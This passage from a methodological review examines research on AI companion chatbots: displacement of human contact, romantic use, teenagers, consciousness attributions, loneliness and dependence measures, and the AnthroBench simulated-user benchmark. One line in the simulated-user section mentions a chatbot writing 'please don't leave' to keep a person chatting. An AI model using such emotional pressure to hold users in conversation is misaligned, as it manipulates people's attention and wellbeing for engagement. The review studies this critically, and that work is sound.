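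The second figure is the better guide to displacement. For the first measure, Xiao asked people whether they agreed, for example, that chatting with AI so often had led them to arrange fewer meetings in person. Someone who hardly uses AI can't easily agree with that, so some correlation with use was inevitable. A correlation of −0.11 means companion use accounts for about 1% of the variation in how often people meet. The survey also can't show whether people who met others less had cut back because of AI or had never met others much.

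Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year. The first survey had 1,182 participants, of whom 439 returned. Users who were more engaged with their companions at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. The researchers multiplied these two links to estimate how much engagement might lower wellbeing through lost company. For intensity of use, in standard deviations:

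−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

By the paper's estimates, lower in-person interaction explains roughly a quarter of the small association between companions and lower wellbeing. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that it "mainly explained" the association. The remaining association was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part explained by in-person interaction. It wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

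More seriously, the researchers asked about time with people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the start. Someone who already had few visitors and therefore chatted a lot would produce the same result as someone who stopped seeing friends after downloading the app. Nearly two-thirds of participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured.

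The follow-up gives clearer evidence about how people come to use chatbots for companionship. People who used Character.AI intensively in the first survey were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, even after accounting for their original purpose. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217. Asking new users why they signed up would therefore miss many who later use a chatbot for companionship.

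People were already talking less before these products existed. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl analysed 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried recorders that captured short samples of sound during the day. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total fall of 28%. Pfeifer suspects that typed messages replaced many of those words. If researchers find that people talk even less today, they would have to show that the decline has sped up before they could blame chatbots.

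A chatbot can also lead to more contact. The same article describes an experiment by Dunn and two colleagues in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and the rest used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared with the AI were more likely to have the conversation. The enhancement hypothesis predicts this kind of benefit.

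### Partners and dating

The evidence on romance is mainly people's own accounts. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, one woman said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another participant had come to care less about finding a human partner, and others said they spent less time with friends. These are clear accounts of AI companions displacing human contact, but they can't show how common this is.

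Other users deny that they are replacing anyone. Nearly all the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, although many objected to having to choose. One 25-year-old user valued a human partner for excitement and unpredictability and an AI partner for stability. But people who would rather have a human partner may still stop looking for one if an AI companion makes being single comfortable enough.

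*My Boyfriend is AI* analyzes 1,506 posts from a Reddit community. Of these, 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships with AI, 4.1% came from people whose human partners knew about their AI relationship, and 0.7% described keeping it secret. These are probably underestimates, because most posts were about something else and people who gradually stop dating may never say so. About 72% of posts came from people who were single or didn't mention a partner, so it is impossible to say how many had given up on finding one.

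The Character.AI survey counts people instead of posts. About 60% of its participants were in a romantic relationship, and single people were 5 percentage points less likely than the others to use the app mainly for companionship. This doesn't fit the popular image of the lonely single man with an AI girlfriend. But people with partners can also withdraw from them, as the woman with the boyfriend did, and the survey didn't measure time spent with partners.

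### Teenagers

Lost time with friends might matter most for adolescents, but the long-term studies include almost none of them. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults, both Character.AI studies required participants to be at least 18, and OpenAI excluded minors, though a few of Hu's students were 17.

In a nationally representative survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. These figures don't show whether teenagers who use companions see their friends less often.

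Findings about adults may not apply to a 14-year-old, who is still learning how to start a conversation, handle an argument and ask someone out. An adult who spends less time with old friends has usually already learned how to make new ones. But school brings most teenagers into contact with other people every day, whether or not they make an effort.

Researchers could ask a large group of teenagers to keep time diaries for one week in every school term, starting before most of them have used a companion chatbot. The diaries would need to record who they were with and whether they were looking at a phone. Asking their friends the same questions would show whether a teenager who turns to a chatbot has withdrawn from her friends or they have stopped inviting her.

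## How well the measurements capture what they claim to

Most findings about how people see chatbots, and how they feel after using them, come from questionnaires, and the wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In the second half of 2024, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% of their participants rated GPT-4o as conscious. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 410 Americans about ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, the median answer was 6, and 43% chose 1.

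### What people mean by "conscious"

The five-point ratings come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which researchers designed for robots. People choose a point between pairs of opposites, such as fake and natural, machine-like and human-like, artificial and lifelike, or unconscious and conscious. Mind-perception scales cover particular abilities instead. Guingrich and Graziano asked people how strongly they agreed that Replika could feel pain, hunger or love, and that it could plan actions, remember or act morally.

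Agreeing with some of these items is easier to defend than agreeing with others. A chatbot that stores past conversations does remember, in a sense, but it can't feel hunger because it has no body. Guingrich and Graziano averaged 22 items into one score, so someone who described the software accurately and someone who believed it was in love could get more similar scores than their views would suggest.

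Another weakness of the Godspeed pair is that "unconscious" also describes a person who has fainted, and a chatbot that answers at once is plainly not unconscious in that sense. In the AnthroBench experiment, one version of the chatbot was told never to claim sentience or emotions, yet people still gave it an average of 3.23 out of 5 on this item, slightly above the midpoint. Many of them were probably using the word loosely.

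The question on the 100-point scale is more precise and gives respondents a clear way to say no. Its results can still sound dramatic, because Colombatto and colleagues also report that 57% of people saw some possibility of consciousness, a figure that treats an answer of 2 the same as an answer of 100. The two studies also differ in their samples and settings, so the wording may not explain the whole gap between their results.

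In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the philosopher Uwe Peters lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "the chatbot is conscious". Someone may say it because it seems to be the expected answer, which is close to politeness. A member of a Replika forum may say it out of loyalty to the group, and another user may be imagining that the chatbot is conscious, as people do with cartoon characters. A cautious person may treat the chatbot as conscious in case it is, without believing that it is. Others do believe it, and a few hold the belief so rigidly that it resembles a delusion.

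Questionnaires rarely distinguish people who believe a chatbot is conscious from people who say so only to be agreeable, but follow-up questions could. For example, researchers could offer participants a small payment for permission to delete the chatbot they had just talked to. Participants who were only being agreeable would have little reason to refuse.

### Ratings compared with behaviour

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT relied on it more. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they thought was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. (The answers came from earlier participants.) People who gave higher consciousness ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice, and perhaps slightly less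 (−0.10). People who rated it as intelligent followed its advice most.

A study that asked only about trust would therefore have misled readers about what people do, at least with geography questions. The result might differ for advice about a marriage, because people might want the adviser to have feelings.

Researchers can also look at how people describe a chatbot in their own words. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to describe the chatbot briefly and analysed the descriptions with AnthroScore, software that estimates whether a human pronoun such as "she" would fit better than "it" where the text mentions the chatbot. At the median, human pronouns were four times as likely as non-human ones for the more human-like version and three times as likely for the other.

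This indirect measure seems to show a much smaller difference than the questionnaire. On the questionnaire, a random user of the human-like version would give a higher score than a random user of the other version about 71% of the time. For AnthroScore, the published statistic implies about 52%, if it covers all 1,101 participants. The paper reports a statistically significant difference, but a gap that small would not be significant, so some descriptions may be missing from the analysis. The questionnaire may also exaggerate the difference, because the human-like version was instructed to present itself as sentient and some people may simply have reported what it told them.

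*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) points out that word-based measures don't record who is attributing a mind to whom. For example, "It understood me" and "I understood it" contain the same verb, but only the first credits the chatbot with understanding.

Even closely related scales can give results that seem to conflict. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared 52 people's ratings after several days of friendly chat with their ratings after journaling. After the chats, Godspeed scores were 0.28 points higher for seeming alive, which was statistically significant, and 0.22 points higher for seeming human, which was not. The two differences are almost the same size, so they don't show that friendly chat makes a chatbot seem alive but not human.

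### One question about loneliness, or twenty

Researchers often measure loneliness with the UCLA scale. Its 20 statements include "I have nobody to talk to", "I feel left out" and "It is difficult for me to make friends", but none contains the word "lonely". Short surveys often ask people directly how lonely they feel. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that men report less loneliness than women when asked directly, but that this gap disappears or reverses with indirect questions.

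Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Mund and colleagues put it at 0.94 for the full UCLA loneliness scale and 0.78 for a three-item version. For three single questions, which they asked the same people up to three times at two-week intervals, it was between 0.71 and 0.82. Earlier estimates for single questions were lower, from about 0.46 to 0.60. *The effect of loneliness on depressive symptoms in the 65+ European population* reports a reliability of 0.69 for the three-item version among Europeans aged 65 and over.

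A single question about loneliness can produce nearly the same overall rate as a scale but classify different people as lonely. Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, compared a direct question with the three-item scale among more than 43,000 middle-aged and older Canadians. The question classified 24% of them as lonely and the scale 23%, but the two gave different results for 19% of people. Fewer than six in ten of the people classified as lonely by the question were also lonely on the scale. Some of this difference may be real, since the question covered the past week and the scale didn't specify a period.

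Longer scales have a drawback too, because they may partly measure sociability rather than loneliness. Mund and colleagues found that sociability was more closely related to scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale than to scores on other loneliness measures. For example, a shy man with two close friends may agree that making friends is difficult without feeling lonely.

### How error changes a correlation

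Chance errors in measurement make two things look less closely related than they are. If the errors are independent of each other, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between loneliness and seeing a chatbot as human-like is 0.40. *Why should I use social chatbots?* reports a reliability of 0.77 for a four-item rating of a chatbot's human-likeness. If loneliness were measured with the full UCLA scale, which has a reliability of 0.94, the observed correlation would be 0.40 × √(0.94 × 0.77), or 0.34. The table shows the observed correlation for other loneliness measures, and how many participants a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting it.

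| Loneliness measure | Reliability | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | 0.94 | 0.34 | 66 |
| UCLA, three items | 0.78 | 0.31 | 80 |
| Single question | 0.71 | 0.30 | 88 |
| Single question, lowest earlier estimate | 0.46 | 0.24 | 137 |

This kind of error can't explain why Guingrich and Graziano found almost no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. They used the full UCLA scale, and using the figures above to correct their correlation of 0.03 would raise it only to about 0.04.

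Measurement error can also create a false link. Suppose lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.30, but chatbots have no effect on loneliness and nobody's loneliness changes. If researchers measure loneliness twice with a single question of reliability 0.71, they will only partly adjust for earlier loneliness, so chatbot use will appear to predict later loneliness with a coefficient of about 0.08. That counts as medium by the benchmarks in the psychotherapy study. With the full UCLA scale, the false coefficient would be 0.02.

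Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question, but not when they used a broader scale. This problem could produce that pattern, unless the analysis separated out each person's usual level of loneliness.

### Dependence

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and one about being unable to bear losing access to it. A separate scale for problematic use covered lost sleep, neglected tasks and failed attempts to cut down. Those are signs of harm, but the scale also includes spending progressively more time on the chatbot, as almost anyone does with a useful new tool. Someone could agree with "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available" because they rely on it for comfort or because they need it for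 work.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared such items with young adults' own reports of whether they depended on AI. The item about always needing a chatbot to be available was among the closest matches, with a correlation of 0.50. But people who considered themselves dependent gave it a median rating of only 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for the others. Counting only people who agreed with the statement would therefore miss many who say they are dependent.

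There is no standard scale for dependence on chatbots, which makes studies hard to compare. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) cites three other dependence scales published in 2025. A strong bond is also not necessarily harmful. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), people who scored higher on a new 20-item bonding scale also tended to report more AI-related flourishing, with a correlation of 0.53.

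### AnthroBench, step by step

Automated tests measure what a chatbot writes but not how people feel about it. For AnthroBench, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turned the 120 questions into 960 opening prompts by rewriting each for eight situations. In the burnout version of the question about childhood, the user says they feel completely drained, remembers when everything was easier, and asks what the chatbot enjoyed as a child.

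Another copy of Gemini then plays the user for five exchanges, with instructions to write brief, casual messages, avoid flattery and stay in character as a human. This gives 4,800 replies for each chatbot.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo then label the replies as judges. Each judge is given one behaviour at a time, with a definition and examples of messages that don't count. "I love going on walks with my dad" would count as a claim to have a family, but "going on walks with your dad sounds like a great idea" would not. The judge writes a short explanation and answers yes or no. It does this three times, and its most common answer becomes its vote. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three judges vote yes. For the 13 behaviours that need a judge, this takes 561,600 answers per chatbot.

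To check the judges, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 37 professional raters to label 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.62 for claims of a personal history but only 0.11 for empathy, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judges' combined labels had a precision (roughly, the share of labels that most raters agreed with) of 0.91 for personal history and 0.64 for empathy.

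According to the paper, the judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But people often disagreed about empathy, so the finding that friendliness was the most common kind of human-like behaviour depends partly on disputed labels. The counts of how often chatbots invented a childhood are much more reliable.

The experiment with 1,101 people found that the behaviours, as a group, matter to users. But the researchers switched nearly all of the behaviours on or off together, so the experiment can't show which ones made the difference. It also compared two extreme versions of one model, so we still don't know whether people would notice a small difference between two chatbots' AnthroBench scores.

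### What a simulated user cannot reveal

Raters scored AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it talked to, but a human-like user isn't necessarily a typical one. When the researchers used other models as the user, or gave it a needy or sceptical character, the frequencies of the behaviours changed but the order of the main categories stayed the same. The order is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

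*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another, and gave all their information at once. After an error, they quietly changed course where real people would complain. Models' opinions of the assistant were also a poor substitute for people's, and GPT-5.1 overrated the assistant's human-likeness by 55%. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

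The gap between simulated and real users may be wider when people confide in a companion chatbot than when they book a flight. Real people sulk, change the subject, come back drunk or stop replying for a week. A simulated user also has no friends to neglect and no sleep to lose. Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot writes "please don't leave", but not whether that message would keep a real person in the conversation.

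### Chat logs, paid volunteers and company research

Donated chat logs contain what people wrote, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories or summaries. But few people are willing to share intimate conversations. Only about a fifth of the participants in the Character.AI survey did so, and they weren't typical of the group. Donors may also leave out whatever embarrasses them most. A company can avoid these problems by analysing everyone's logs, as OpenAI did, but to protect privacy it may not let anyone check how the software labelled the conversations. Neither kind of log records whether users spend time with other people after chatting.

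Many of the experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They are used to surveys, and some are inattentive. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 of 500 participants because they too often couldn't say what ChatGPT had just advised. Careless answers especially distort estimates of rare beliefs. If 90 attentive people give an average consciousness rating of 12 out of 100 and ten others click at random, averaging 50, the overall average rises to about 16.

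Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 to people who completed all three weeks of their study, so participants' daily visits to Replika are weaker evidence of habit than what they did after the payments stopped. Payment also limits the evidence about habits from the month-long British trial.

Companies have the models, data and money that large studies need, but they also have an interest in the results. Researchers at Google ran AnthroBench and the ten-country study, and OpenAI staff worked on the four-week ChatGPT trial. In AnthroBench, Gemini was one of the chatbots tested, and it also played the user and served as one of three judges. The other two judges could outvote it, and Google published the code, so anyone can repeat the test with different models. Outsiders can't repeat analyses of OpenAI's private logs. Company involvement is a reason to give more weight to results that others can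 check, though it doesn't make a finding false.

The choice of question can also favour a company, even if the data contain no errors. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested trust after a short, low-stakes chat. A critic of the industry might have spent the same money studying lonely users over six months.

### Results that outlive the model

A company can change its chatbot several times before a study of it appears in print. The scoping review by Li and colleagues calls companion AI "a moving target", because providers keep changing the models, hidden instructions, memory and rules. The review recommends repeated audits and public records of changes that affect safety. Without such records, researchers who fail to reproduce a result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the product has changed.

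AnthroBench's published percentages describe model versions from mid-2024 and are weak evidence about their successors, but the test is easy to repeat. A month-long trial with thousands of people is much harder to repeat. Its results may stay valid longer if they concern something general, such as how people respond to warmth, than if they depend on one model's particular behavior.

People's views of chatbots also change over time. The share of participants who said ChatGPT had no consciousness at all rose from 33% in an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming to 43% in a second study 13 months later. The two studies aren't fully comparable because the second added the advice task, but growing familiarity could also explain the rise.

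The table lists what each method can establish when researchers use it well.

| Method | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness ratings after a chat | One version of a chatbot seems more human than another |
| Detailed questions about consciousness | How many people say they believe it, when they can clearly say no |
| Choices about advice, money or saying goodbye | What people do in that particular situation |
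| Single loneliness question | Roughly how common loneliness is in a large group |
| Full loneliness scale | Whether groups differ in loneliness, or change over time |
| Simulated users and model judges | How often one version of a chatbot produces a behaviour in response to given prompts |
| Donated chat logs | What the donors and their chatbots wrote to each other |
| Randomised trial with real users | What a given chatbot or amount of use does to people like the participants, for as long as the trial lasts |
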